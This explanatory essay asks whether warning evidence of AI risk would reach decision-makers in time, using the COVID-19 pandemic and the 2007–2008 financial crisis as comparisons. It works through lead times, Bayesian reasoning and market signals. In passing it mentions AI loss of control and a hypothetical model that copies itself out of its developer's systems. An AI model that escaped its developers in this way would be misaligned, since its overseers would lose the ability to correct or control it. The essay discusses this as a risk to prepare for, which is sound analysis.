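# How the evidence on AI risk differs from the evidence in past crises

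## When does evidence of a coming crisis reach decision-makers in time to help?

Researchers and policy analysts often use past crises, such as the COVID-19 pandemic and the financial crisis of 2007–2008, to judge how well societies will handle the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Early in the pandemic, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna pointed out in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* that governments had earlier epidemics to learn from and that Western countries had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China. Most made poor use of both. She concluded that even a gradual arrival of advanced AI, which would offer similar advantages, could still go badly. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy institute Chatham House, examines the financial crisis,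 the pandemic and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack for lessons about a future AI crisis.

Anyone who compares AI risk to past crises assumes that evidence about AI will arrive roughly as it did for a virus or a failing bank. A pandemic produces case counts and deaths, and a banking crisis produces falling prices and failed banks. These observable results are feedback that shows decision-makers whether their picture of a danger is right. Some AI risks may produce very little feedback before they cause serious harm. If so, a society could respond worse to AI than it did to COVID-19 even if it reasoned just as well.

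The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI risks into three groups. Malicious use, or misuse, covers people who use AI for fraud, cyberattacks or the development of biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions occur without the user intending harm, and they include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from wide adoption and include lost jobs, weakened human judgement and, in an example from Wilkinson and colleagues, a simultaneous failure at the main AI providers that brings down banks, hospitals and food distribution.

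Bengio and colleagues describe robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity risks, while the case for dangers from future capabilities rests on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they drew on work published before December 2025, and such judgements quickly become outdated.

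### Five tests of usable evidence

Evidence of a coming crisis can be useless to the people who have to respond. Whether it helps depends on five properties, which are easiest to see in a simple case such as a river flood.

- It is visible. Someone who can respond, or who will report to those who can, is able to observe it. A gauge upstream shows the water rising.
- It comes early enough. The gauge stands far enough upstream that the town has hours in which to move people.
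- It is diagnostic. The observation is much more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Gauges rarely show a two-metre rise when no flood is coming.
- It has precedents. Earlier events were similar enough to supply a base rate and a known response. The town keeps records of past floods and knows which streets went under.
- It is commonly recognised. Everyone who must act knows of the danger, knows that the others know, and so on, a state called common knowledge. A siren has this effect, because each household hears it and knows that the neighbours hear it too.

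The river gauge passes all five tests. A signal that fails only one may still be useless, and the remedy depends on which one it fails. Visibility, for instance, depends on who has access to the data. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures, so a developer's staff could clearly see a warning sign that no government can see.

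### Lead time and delay

The requirement that evidence come early enough can be put as an inequality. Lead time is the time between the first usable signal and the point after which the harm can no longer be prevented. A response succeeds only if

lead time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act.

Suppose an accurate river gauge first registers a rise twelve hours before the flood crest reaches a town. The river authority needs one hour to notice and confirm the reading, the council needs three to order an evacuation, and moving people takes six. The whole process takes ten hours, leaving two to spare. If the council waits for further readings and takes six hours instead of three, the process takes thirteen hours, and the water arrives while people are still on the road.

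Lead time also depends on which signal it is measured from. Chatham House records that the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some British hospital organisations shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough, and an independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Officials had only hours after the first infections, too little time for much deliberation. But specialists already knew about the software flaw the attackers used, and the lead time was far longer if measured from its discovery.

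Estimates of how long decision-makers would have to respond to an AI crisis range from minutes to years. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts industrial accidents, which unfold over hours or days, with AI malfunctions that could spread across connected networks in minutes, too fast for any committee to meet. Krakovna considered a "slow takeoff", which the researcher Paul Christiano defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Decision-makers would then have years to act, and the other four tests would be harder to meet than this one.

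Institutions can shorten the delays by making some decisions before a crisis. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of the International Health Regulations, which require states to report certain health events within a fixed time. But the paper also notes that health and nuclear authorities built this capacity over decades, largely by handling real events, and that with AI, shorter response times and more severe harm could make learning this way unacceptable or impossible.

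### How far a signal should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the idea of a diagnostic signal exact. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9: one chance that the danger is real against nine that it is not. The rule is

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio,

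where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not real. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* calls this ratio the Bayes factor and treats it as the measure of how strong a piece of evidence is.

A person who puts the probability of danger at 10% may then see a signal that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. That is a real change, but the person can still reasonably think there is probably no danger. If the signal were a hundred times as likely under danger, the odds would rise to 100:9, or about 92%. If it were equally likely either way, the estimate would stay at 10%, however alarming or reassuring the signal looked.

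Weak signals can add up. A signal has a likelihood ratio of 3 if it is three times as likely when a crisis is coming as when one is not. For someone who starts by putting the chance of a crisis at 10%, two independent signals of this strength have a combined ratio of 9 and raise the estimate to 50%, and a third raises it to 75%. Three newspaper stories about one laboratory test are not independent, so they count as a single signal. The result also depends on the starting estimate. A signal with a ratio of 100 raises an estimate of 1% to about 50% and an estimate of 10% to about 92%. Two people who reach these different results have both reasoned correctly, and they will probably disagree about what to do.

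In practice, the hard part of the ratio to estimate is the denominator, which is how often the signal appears when nothing is wrong. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article on industrial safety, discusses a tank that explodes after a series of near misses. The near misses gave managers a particular reason to worry about tanks only if tanks had more of them than other parts of the plant. Otherwise the warning looks clear only in hindsight, though after the explosion most people think managers should have heeded it. Before an accident, safety professionals tend to see the same events as warnings, while everyone else tends to see them as false alarms. The same problem arises when people treat AI incidents as "warning shots", events of limited harm that reveal a larger danger of the same kind. Without some idea of how often harmless systems produce similar incidents, nobody can estimate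 the ratio.

### Learning from poor feedback and from few events

People usually judge such ratios from experience, which can mislead them. The psychologist Robin Hogarth gave the example of a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for recognising typhoid fever in its first stages. The physician felt patients' tongues to make his predictions, which were invariably right, but he was carrying the infection from patient to patient on his hands.

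Hogarth called a learning environment wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links each outcome to the judgement that preceded it. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines the distinction more exactly by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they apply what they have learned. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

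The running example is a manager who selects job applicants by a test. If the manager hires only people who score above 10, nobody learns how the low scorers would have performed. If the people hired also get excellent mentors, the mentoring improves their performance and makes the test look better than it is. If the local university lowers its standards and the best candidates stop applying, the manager may not notice that the pool has changed. More data may not help in any of these cases. For example, hiring another thousand people who score above 10 would teach the manager nothing about those who don't.

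Successful prevention can make a danger look smaller than it is. If a health ministry stops outbreaks early, few grow large, and the finance ministry may come to think that outbreaks are mild. With AI, people learn from present systems but need to predict how more capable ones will behave. Krakovna compares this with SARS, the coronavirus epidemic of 2003. Governments learned from it, but the lessons did not carry over well to COVID-19, which people could transmit without symptoms. More capable AI may likewise have properties that weaker systems lack. But the causes of AI misbehaviour may also stay much the same as systems improve, even while the effects grow, in which case early experience would be very useful. Hogarth and colleagues allow that experience can still be a reliable guide in a changing environment if people can infer the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons.

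Simulation is one suggested remedy. In experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people who watched the outcomes of a random process one after another gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. But the experimenters already knew the probabilities they were simulating. Nobody knows the probability of losing control of AI, so a simulation can train people to respond to it but cannot show how likely it is.

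Having few events to learn from is a separate problem from having bad feedback. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations learn when "history is not generous with experience". They examined two strategies. An organisation can draw more detail and more points of view from a single event, or it can simulate experience it never had. A later paper, *Experiencing the Improbable*, distinguishes treating rare events as probabilities, usually calculated from how often they occur, from trying to make sense of each one as a singular event. One serious AI incident gives almost no basis for estimating a frequency, but people may still learn a great deal from it about how a safeguard failed.

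March and colleagues also identified a tension that affects common recognition. An organisation needs its members to agree on what an event meant and to be right about it. Evidence from many events helps them do both. After only one or two, a group can agree on a wrong explanation, or individuals can find the right one and fail to persuade anyone else.

### Evidence that others recognise too

Agreement matters because most responses to a large danger require many parties to act together. Mengesha cites experiments with games in which players pay into a common fund, and all suffer a loss if the total falls below a threshold. When players do not know the threshold or how bad the loss would be, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Each doubts that the others will pay. Laboratory games are very different from negotiations between governments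 or AI companies, but they show that people who each know about a danger may still fail to act together.

Shared categories save time in an emergency. The International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a standard classification of nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries don't have to argue about terms. Mengesha argues that AI harms often lack such clear boundaries, and asks how officials would classify a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself further.

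Chatham House identifies agreement on the diagnosis as one of the main differences between the crises it compares. In 2008 officials understood how financial contagion worked and had a common language for it, whereas in the pandemic governments disputed the origin of the virus and the standing of experts. The comparison concerns the response once the crisis had begun, so officials' agreement in 2008 does not show that they recognised the danger before banks failed.

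### Three causes of a slow response

When a government responds late, the evidence may have been missing, decision-makers may have misread it, or they may have understood it and not acted. Only misreading is an epistemic failure, which means holding beliefs or drawing conclusions that the available evidence doesn't support. Missing evidence calls for better measurement and disclosure, while misreading calls for better analysis. If decision-makers understood the danger and still did nothing, another study will probably change little, because they lacked money, authority or an incentive to act.

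Krakovna's account of early 2020 includes two of these causes. People who dismissed the virus as "just like the flu" as late as March were misreading what was by then plentiful evidence. The failure to stock up on protective equipment, after years of expert warnings about an outbreak, looks more like a failure to act on a risk that governments had acknowledged. Wilkinson and colleagues see the same pattern in the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the financial crisis, where experts had long understood the risks but political resistance gave way only after a visible failure. Mengesha suggests this happens because everyone benefits from preparation but only a few must slow down or pay for it, which tempts each party to leave the job to others.

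Real cases are often mixed. A specialist may understand a danger that a minister has misread, and a company may hold data that neither of them has seen. A late response is also not always a mistake. An official who puts the danger at 25% and declines to close an industry may have weighed the evidence correctly. Whether that is the right choice depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly and how much from failing to act when the danger is real, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Telling the causes apart requires records of which figures existed on a given day, who had them and what those people concluded at the time.

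## What could governments see in the first months of COVID-19?

Almost day-by-day records exist for the first months of COVID-19. In *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reconstructed events from published studies, government submissions, interviews and internal papers of the World Health Organization (WHO). The panel's members acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight and that decision-makers at the time faced great uncertainty.

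### From a hospital cluster to a global alarm

In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed patients with pneumonia they could not explain. Many had visited the same seafood market, but some had not. In one family, the mother had been to the market, and her husband and son had similar chest scans even though they had not been there. By the end of the month, there were signs that the disease probably spread from person to person, but no proof.

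Wuhan's health authority alerted hospitals on 30 December. A business publication reported the alert the next morning, and the WHO learned of it that day through three separate routes, then alerted all governments on 5 January. The reports spread quickly, but genetic analyses later dated the origin of the virus to October or November, so they came at least a month after the first infections. They also left out people too mildly ill to go to hospital.

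A careful official would not have predicted a pandemic from these reports alone. According to the Independent Panel's *Second report on progress* (2021), the WHO tracked 1,483 epidemic events between 2011 and 2018, and declared six international emergencies between 2007 and January 2021. On those figures, well under 1% of epidemic events become international emergencies.

Stronger signals came in January. Scientists published the genome of a new coronavirus on 11 January, and Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January. Chinese state media reported the first known death on 11 January. Firstpost's *Timeline of the coronavirus* (2020) records that the man, aged 61, also had abdominal tumours and chronic liver disease, so his death was weak evidence of how dangerous the virus was to healthy people.

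Officials gave conflicting messages about whether the virus spread between people. On 14 January, the WHO's technical lead told reporters that limited human-to-human transmission might have occurred, according to the WHO's *Archived: WHO Timeline – COVID-19* (2020). The Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response* lists a WHO news release from the same day stating that there was no clear evidence of such transmission, and a closed conference call that day in which Chinese health officials warned of a major public health event. On 20 January, Chinese experts confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people.

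The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. It met again on 30 January, and the WHO then declared one, the highest alert under its rules. This was a month after the first public report and about a week after the Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria. By that day, 18 countries outside China had cases, 98 in total according to the panel and 82 according to the WHO's timeline. Many people did not realise that this was the highest alert, and in February they pressed the WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that its emergency rules do not define. The WHO did so on 11 March, when countries had reported 118,000 cases.

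### What case counts and hospital admissions missed

The small number of cases found outside China in January was weaker evidence than it seemed that the virus was not yet spreading locally. Most people who tested positive had travelled to China, but many countries at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan. Those tests would have found only travellers whether or not the virus was spreading locally, so the result had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

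Li, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, estimated how many infections the Chinese counts had missed. They simulated the spread of the virus among 375 Chinese cities, using phone-location data from the 2018 Lunar New Year to represent travel. Their model included both documented infections, which doctors had confirmed, and undocumented ones. They adjusted the model until its output matched the cases cities reported for 10–23 January 2020, before the travel restrictions. Data from many cities helped to separate the two groups, because if most infections went unseen, the virus would turn up in distant cities sooner than the known patients could have carried it.

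They concluded that only 14% of infections had been documented, with a 95% credible interval of 10–18%. The other 86% were about half as contagious per person, but drove the epidemic because there were so many of them. When the researchers made undocumented infections non-contagious in the model, reported cases fell by 79%. Infection rates among foreigners evacuated from Wuhan supported the estimate. The total number of infections was much less certain. The estimate for those two weeks was about 16,800, with a plausible range of 3,800 to 30,300.

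Case counts also lagged behind infections. In the best-fitting model, laboratories confirmed cases nine days after people became infectious. The study itself did not appear until 16 March, five days after the WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic.

Hospital admissions depended less than case counts on who qualified for a test, because people who are very ill go to hospital anyway. But patients usually did not arrive until a week or more after infection, and admissions missed everyone who recovered at home. Pneumonia is also common in winter, so hospitals could mistake early COVID-19 for ordinary pneumonia. In the United Kingdom, government advisers heard only in the second week of March that hospitals were about to test every pneumonia patient. Days later they concluded that the country had more cases than they had thought. They had underestimated the number partly because data took five to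 seven days to reach epidemic modellers.

### How many infections one death implies

Deaths are hard to overlook, but they were the last sign of spread to appear. Suppose infections double every three days, 1% of infected people die, and those deaths occur 21 days after infection.

- One death implies that about 100 people had caught the virus three weeks earlier.
- Twenty-one days is seven doublings, and 2⁷ = 128.
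- By the day of the death, about 100 × 128 = 12,800 people have caught it.

If all transmission stopped that day, about 128 of those people would still die unless treatment improved. Confirmed cases would also understate the scale of the problem. Li and colleagues estimated that people became infectious about 3.7 days after infection, that confirmation took another nine days, and that tests caught 14% of infections. A health ministry in this example would see one death and roughly 100 confirmed cases.

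The estimate depends heavily on the doubling time. If infections double every six days instead of every three, the same death implies only about 1,100 infections. The fatality rate matters less, since halving it to 0.5% only doubles the estimate, to 25,600. A single death is also a small sample, because the first person to die may do so unusually soon or late after infection. The figure of 12,800 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but even a tenth of it would be far more infections than the ministry could see.

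### Why people underestimate exponential growth

Better data would not have helped people who misjudged the growth in the data they had. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when confirmed US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line, were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 46%.

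In the third experiment, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Cases would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Half of the participants first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. Their final forecasts were 173% higher than those of the other half, and they were more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown.

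This is an epistemic failure in the strict sense, because both groups had the same figures and one drew much worse conclusions from them. The participants were members of the public, so the experiments do not show that ministers or their advisers made the same mistake. Knowing about the bias does not prevent it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment in which more than 80% of participants expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, and then most did so themselves. They did better when the researchers described growth as a doubling time instead of a daily percentage.

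### The modelled cost of a week's delay

When infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week. *COVID-19 Projections*, from the Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, summarises a study by Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman that estimated how many deaths the United States would have avoided by acting earlier. They fitted a model to reported cases and deaths, then re-ran the epidemic as if the control measures of 15 March had begun on 8 March. In that scenario, 32,335 fewer people would have died by 3 May, a reduction of 49%. Starting two weeks early instead of one would have prevented 91% of deaths.

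*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* modelled England and found that locking down a week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by 74%. The UK's official Covid inquiry later estimated that it would have reduced England's first-wave deaths by 48%, or 23,000, according to RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025).

These estimates point in the same direction, but they rest on similar assumptions. If growth is exponential and the same measures work equally well a week sooner, a large reduction in infections follows almost automatically. An epidemic one-fifth the size, for example, means 80% fewer infections. It is much less certain that the measures would have worked equally well. Pei, Kandula and Shaman called their scenarios idealised and noted that people may comply less when they are not yet aware of the risk. Fewer people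 had died by 8 March than by 15 March, so there was less evidence to persuade the public to comply.

Another analysis, *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders*, found that the timing of orders shifted the peak in cases and deaths by only about a day overall, though the effect was stronger in regions that acted late. It measured when the peak came, not how many people died before it, so the result is consistent with orders having saved many lives. It is still a reason not to treat 49% as a measurement. The case for acting early in a fast epidemic does not depend on such an exact figure, because infections can multiply fivefold during a week spent waiting for better data.

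### What earlier epidemics taught, and where they misled

SARS, the closest precedent, gave officials good reason to expect that a related virus would spread between people. The WHO drew on experience with SARS and the related disease MERS for its 10 January guidance on protecting health workers. SARS had also led governments in parts of Asia to set up clear chains of command for outbreaks.

People with SARS were most infectious after they fell ill, so health workers could stop the disease largely by finding and isolating the sick. That wasn't enough for COVID-19, because people without symptoms could spread it. Li and colleagues saw a hint of this in their data. Infections were confirmed nine days after people became infectious but only 6.6 days after their symptoms began, which suggests that many were contagious for two days or more before they felt ill.

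Governments could judge the likely severity of COVID-19 against two very different influenza pandemics. The 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people, and American cities responded by closing schools and banning gatherings. It showed how bad a respiratory pandemic could be, but it hit young adults unusually hard, whereas COVID-19 was most dangerous to the old. The 2009 pandemic also spread around the world quickly but was much milder than many had feared. Someone who had 2009 in mind could accept that the new virus would spread everywhere and still expect little harm.

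Past epidemics also gave a poor idea of how long the response would last. The British modelling study *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* began with 12-week scenarios because, it reported, measures such as school closures had typically lasted between a week and three months. The Independent Panel found that the scores health bodies had used to rate countries' preparedness also failed to predict how well countries contained the virus, perhaps because the scores took too little account of leadership and politics.

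### What feedback settled and what it left open

Some disputes ended quickly. It was unclear for about three weeks whether the virus spread between people, and for only a little longer whether strict measures could slow it. Li and colleagues estimated that each infected person in China infected 2.38 others on average before 23 January, and 0.98 from 24 January to 8 February. Several things changed at once in those weeks, including how readily people sought care, and they advised caution. But a figure near 1 was strong evidence that the epidemic could be controlled.

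Antibody tests detect past infections, so they provided a check on case counts that included people who had not qualified for a test at the time. In New York State, they indicated that 10–20% of people had caught the virus by late April, when only about 2% had tested positive (*Significant relaxation of SARS-CoV-2-targeted non-pharmaceutical interventions may result in profound mortality*).

In later waves governments could adjust as they went. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* describes how, in 2021, German authorities set restrictions according to the state of the epidemic while people took their own precautions. It estimates that neither would have been enough alone. The feedback was still slow. At the *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus*, in March 2020, the British government's scientific advisers expected to wait two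 to three weeks to see the effect of any measure. The lag could also mislead governments that relaxed restrictions, because reported cases kept falling for a while after infections had begun to rise.

Other disputes outlasted the emergency. The official death toll is about 7 million, while estimates of excess deaths cited by Chatham House range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. The origin of the virus and the value of lockdowns also remain contested. When the UK inquiry published its findings in November 2025, a commentary in UnHerd (2025) accused it of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. Case counts can show whether an epidemic is growing or shrinking, but not what would have happened under a different policy, so researchers have to model that or infer it from places that differed in many other ways.

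### COVID-19 on the five tests

The score depends on the date, because the evidence improved as the time left to use it shrank.

| Test | 5 January | 30 January | 11 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Partly: one cluster of 44 known cases | Partly: thousands of cases, but most early infections missed | Yes, though counts were still far too low |
| Early enough | Yes | Yes in most countries | Too late to prevent a pandemic, in time to reduce the harm |
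| Diagnostic | Weakly: most clusters stay small | Strongly: a new virus spreading between people in several countries | Very strongly |
| Has precedents | Yes for the type of virus, no for silent spread | The same | The same, with Wuhan as a new and closer example |
| Commonly recognised | No | No, despite the declaration | Largely |

The best time to act was around 30 January, when the evidence was already strong and the WHO's emergency committee believed that countries could still interrupt the spread by finding and isolating cases early. But the Independent Panel concluded that most countries did not fully appreciate the threat in February, and that waiting seemed the less burdensome choice while its severity remained uncertain. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four governments in the United Kingdom did know that up to 80% of the population could catch the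 virus in a reasonable worst case. That figure was not a forecast, however, and the inquiry's chair accepted that ministers had at first lacked access to data, as Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports. In the six weeks between the emergency declaration and the WHO's use of the word "pandemic", growing counts of cases and deaths made the danger hard to dispute.

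## What could regulators see before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis?

Regulators had very different evidence in the two phases of the financial crisis. During the build-up, from the early 2000s to mid-2007, banks and investors took on more and more exposure to American house prices while most measures of risk stayed low. In the panic, which began in August 2007, lenders withdrew money from financial firms, and market prices reflected the withdrawals within days. The investment bank Lehman Brothers did not fail until 15 September 2008, thirteen months after the panic began.

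### How calm markets let exposure grow

Banks often decide how much to own by looking at how much prices have moved recently. Suppose a bank has equity of 10, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses. It follows the rule that a loss of three standard deviations, which it considers very unlikely, must not exceed its equity. The most it can hold is then

assets = equity ÷ (3 × volatility),

where volatility is the standard deviation of the return on its assets.

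- At a volatility of 2%, the bank can hold assets of 10 ÷ 0.06 = 167.
- If volatility falls to 1%, it can hold 10 ÷ 0.03 = 333.
- If volatility then returns to 2%, a three-standard-deviation loss on those 333 is 20, twice the bank's equity.

The bank follows its rule the whole time it grows. A supervisor who checks its estimated worst loss sees 10 both before and during the calm. But during the calm, a 3% fall in the value of the bank's assets is enough to wipe out its equity, compared with 6% before. When volatility rises again, the bank has to sell half its assets to comply with the rule. If many banks sell at once, prices fall and volatility rises further, so they have to sell even more.

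*A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, by Brunnermeier and Sannikov, describes a "volatility paradox", in which calm conditions can leave the financial system more vulnerable to a crisis. In the model, skilled investors borrow to buy productive assets. When outside shocks are small, they pay out more of their profits and keep a smaller cushion against losses. After a large enough loss, they have to sell to less skilled owners, who will pay only a low price. Most of the turbulence in a crisis then comes from this selling rather than from the original shock.

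When the economists cut the level of outside risk in the model a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%, the largest volatility that the system generated by itself fell only from 6.64% to 6.33%. The expected time for the economy to slide from its normal state into the crisis region fell to about an eighth. Lower risk still helped, as the share of time spent in that region dropped from 14% to 3%, but below a certain level of risk that share stopped falling. The model therefore implies that calm is weak evidence of safety, not that it is a sign of danger, because a fragile system can look as quiet as a sturdy one.

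This is theory, and Brunnermeier and Sannikov say only that it is consistent with what happened. The crisis followed the "Great Moderation", a long period in which output and other economic measures fluctuated unusually little. Many people took this stability as a reason for confidence.

### What was public and what was hidden

House prices and the growth of lending were public. According to *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012), lenders made about $2.5 trillion of subprime mortgages between 2001 and 2006, almost half of it in the last two of those years. Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records, little proof of income or no deposit.

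Detailed data on the loans were also available. Banks bundled the loans into securities and sold them in slices, or tranches, with the lowest-rated taking losses first. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) describes how issuers published monthly figures on every loan in a pool, including its interest rate, its balance and whether the borrower was behind on payments. A code marked the loans that had been made without checking the borrower's income. The data were free, and regulators could read them as easily as investors could.

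The delinquency rate, the share of borrowers behind on payments, was a poor warning for a different reason. Gorton and Metrick explain that lenders designed subprime mortgages so that borrowers would refinance after two or three years, when the interest rate jumped. While house prices rose, a borrower who could not afford the loan could usually refinance or sell, because the house had gained value. The delinquency rate would therefore have been low whether or not borrowers could repay, and it became informative only when prices stopped rising.

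It was much harder to find out who would bear the losses. Banks were supposed to pass mortgage risk on to investors such as pension funds, but they kept a great deal of it. Some of it was in structured investment vehicles and similar entities, which borrowed short-term to buy long-term securities and did not appear on the balance sheets of the banks that set them up. Banks also kept collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities built largely from the lower-rated slices of other mortgage securities. Foote and colleagues reproduce an estimate that, on the eve of the crisis, investment banks and other securities dealers held $130 billion of housing-related CDOs, more than a quarter of the total. Lehman Brothers published that estimate in April 2008, eight months into the panic, and it broke down holdings by type of institution, not by firm.

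Economists disagree about how opaque the securities were. In *Is the 2007 U.S. Sub-Prime Financial Crisis So Different?*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2008) argue that complex bundling made them extremely opaque once house prices fell. Foote and colleagues reply that investors had standard software that could work out the cash flows, and that later research found it could value even CDOs accurately throughout the crisis. Both can be partly right. An investor with the software could work out what a security would be worth after a given fall in house prices, but not how many such securities other banks held or how those banks had financed them.

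### Analysts who knew the losses but doubted the fall

In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated how a pool of new subprime loans would perform under five house-price scenarios and gave each scenario a probability. Foote and colleagues reprint the results.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Strong (unnamed in the original) | Up 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
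| Base | Growth slows to 5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The loss estimates were good. By 2012, forecasters expected losses of about 22% on loans from that half-year. That is worse than the "meltdown" figure, but house prices had also fallen further than in that scenario, and the result fits the relationship the analysts had drawn between prices and losses. Analysts at JPMorgan made similarly accurate estimates by comparing subprime losses across cities where house prices had moved differently.

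The mistake was in the probabilities assigned to the scenarios. With those probabilities, the expected loss is 6.0%, close to what earlier subprime pools had lost and low enough for investors to make money. Swapping the probabilities of the base and meltdown scenarios, without changing any loss estimates, nearly doubles the expected loss to 11.2%.

Whether this was an epistemic failure depends on which probability one looks at. A 30% chance that prices would rise by at least 8% a year for years is hard to defend, given a widely circulated calculation by the economist Robert Shiller that American house prices grew by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. A low probability for a nationwide fall is easier to defend, at least in 2005. Academic economists were then arguing about whether prices were too high and, as Foote and colleagues point out, had no theory for predicting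 when a boom would end.

The excuse became less convincing as the data came in. JPMorgan's analysts published regular updates on house prices, with a delay of about six weeks to two months, and for almost a year they explained each piece of bad news as temporary. In December 2006 they reported wider declines with early signs of stabilisation, and in February 2007 they reported "tentative stabilization". In September 2007 they described prices as "near bottom". The title of the November report began with the word "UGLY!", because prices had fallen at double-digit rates in August and September.

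Some investors read the same evidence differently. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had never traded mortgages before, bet against subprime securities in 2006 and 2007 and made $15 billion. His success shows that someone could reach the right conclusion from the available data. It is weaker evidence that the conclusion was obvious, because people forget the investors who bet on a crash years too early.

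### Thirteen months of market feedback

Once the trouble reached banks, evidence came quickly. Financial firms relied on short-term loans, many of them repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a lender hands over cash and takes a security as collateral, and the borrower promises to buy it back later, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. If the lender gives $80 for a security worth $100, the "haircut" is 20%. Nervous lenders can ask for a bigger haircut, charge a higher rate or refuse to renew the loan.

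In *The Flight from Maturity*, Gorton, Metrick and Xie grouped prices and rates from several markets and used a statistical test to find the dates when each group's behaviour changed abruptly.

- On 4 January 2007, the change came in indices of subprime mortgage securities.
- On 23 July, it came in repo rates and in the cost of insuring against default by large financial firms.
- On 8 August, it reached unsecured lending between banks and the market for commercial paper, which is short-term company debt.
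- On 23 October, lenders sharply raised repo haircuts.
- On 3 January 2008, it reached share prices and the cost of insuring ordinary companies' debt.

The test uses data from after each date, so nobody could have got the same result on the day. It also cannot detect gradual change. But traders and central banks could see the underlying prices as they moved, and the first break in mortgage indices came seven months before the break in lending between banks. In a pandemic, by contrast, deaths reflect infections from weeks earlier.

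A common measure of strain is the gap between the rate at which banks lend to each other without collateral and the overnight indexed swap rate, which is nearly risk-free. The gap widens when banks start to doubt each other, and it jumped in August 2007. Gorton and Metrick compared it with the prices of 392 securities and related assets, many of which had nothing to do with housing. The market value of securities backed by assets such as car loans and credit cards moved with the gap, and not with the subprime index. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, but it suggests that by then lenders were more worried about the banks borrowing from them than about mortgages.

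Haircuts show why that fear was dangerous. The average haircut in their data rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. If banks finance $10 trillion of securities through repos and the haircut rises from zero to 20%, they have to find $2 trillion elsewhere or sell securities. ICMA, a trade association for firms in the capital markets, objects that this account's calibration is fundamentally flawed and that it overstates the role of repos in the panic. The dispute affects estimates of the size of the run on repos, but lenders also withdrew from commercial paper and the banks' investment vehicles, so the evidence of a wider run does not depend on repos alone.

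Regulators could also see firms failing. JPMorgan bought the investment bank Bear Stearns in a rescue in March 2008, and customers rushed to withdraw their money from the mortgage lender IndyMac in July. Regulators therefore had two warnings in the year before Lehman failed about firms' heavy reliance on money that lenders could withdraw at short notice.

But quick feedback didn't show regulators some of what they most needed to know. From August 2007 to September 2008, the gap between bank lending rates and the swap rate stayed high but moved within a narrow range, so it could easily look as if the crisis had stabilised. Gorton and colleagues found that fragility was growing during this period. Nervous lenders agreed to lend only for shorter periods, so more debt came due each day and more firms depended on lenders renewing it. Longer loans also became more expensive than overnight ones,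 which anyone following the rates on both could have seen.

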